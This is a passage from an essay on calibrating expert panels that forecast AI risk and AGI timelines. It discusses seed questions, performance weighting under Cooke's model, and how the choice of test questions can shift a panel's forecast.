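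Predicting an agent's hidden benchmark score is easier than forecasting AI risk, because the panel can usually estimate the score from those of similar agents. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasts of AI risk are mostly about systems more capable than any today, so a good score on the rest of the test is weak evidence that a panel, human or artificial, can judge the harm such systems could cause.

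In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. AI had apparently already reached that level when the experts predicted it would happen in the future, so their forecast of the date accidentally became a seed question. But the study didn't test how well the experts could judge how much an ability adds to the danger, which is a different skill from knowing what AI can do.

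These methods may soon matter for regulation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. The paper lists getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the field's unsolved problems.

### Seed questions for a date decades away

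No panel on AI timelines appears to have used seed questions to weight its members. ESPAI, LEAP, XPT and the MIT study all publish results that give well-calibrated members no more weight than poorly calibrated ones. The obvious objection to weighting members by their answers to seed questions is that no suitable questions exist, since nobody has seen AGI arrive.

Researchers have used Cooke's model to forecast the effects of unprecedented events in other fields. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to forecast prices after Britain left the European Union, which no country had done under similar conditions. Although the event was new, the experts still had to judge how far prices would move, so the seed questions could test them on past changes in food prices.

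An organiser could test experts on AI timelines with at least two kinds of question. The first is about benchmark results that the organiser has but hasn't yet published, or that will come out within months. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate AI milestones, which would supply more questions of this kind. The second is about the history of older technologies, such as how many years passed between the first sale of some industrial machine and its use in half of the factories in a given country. The cases should be obscure enough that few experts would know the answer.

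Benchmark questions and historical questions would probably favour different people. Someone who extrapolates recent trends should do well on benchmarks during a fast period, and someone who takes the long view should do well on questions about machines that spread slowly. Suppose Ana's calibration score is 0.5 on benchmark questions and 0.05 on historical ones, Carla's scores are the reverse, and the two are equally informative. If the organiser uses only benchmark questions, Ana gets ten times Carla's weight and the panel expects AGI in the 2030s. Using only historical questions reverses the weights and moves the forecast towards the end of the century. The organiser would in effect choose the date by choosing the seed questions. This is a serious objection to performance weights for timelines, because disagreement over which history to trust is what divided the XPT teams.

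Experts' knowledge may not carry over from questions about benchmarks to questions about factories, but a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow might, so seed questions (those with known answers) may still be useful. An organiser can test this by giving every member both kinds of question. If the members who are overconfident on one kind are also overconfident on the other, the habit is general, and there is a case for widening their ranges for AGI too, while leaving their central dates alone. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, neither is a good reason to adjust anyone's forecast for 2050.

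LEAP could try this with little change. Its members already give 25%, 50% and 75% points, which make four bins of equal probability. With ten questions, the expected number of answers would be 2.5 in every bin, instead of 0.5 in each of the outer two, so the chi-square approximation would work better. But these bins wouldn't test the extremes of a forecast, where the earliest and latest dates lie.

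Probabilities of catastrophe are harder to test in this way. If an expert gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and is right, about three should happen. If the correct figure is 0.1%, there is about a three-in-four chance that none will. It would therefore take hundreds of seed questions to learn whether an expert's 1% estimates are accurate, and the MIT panel's members were already estimating up to 24 risks each.
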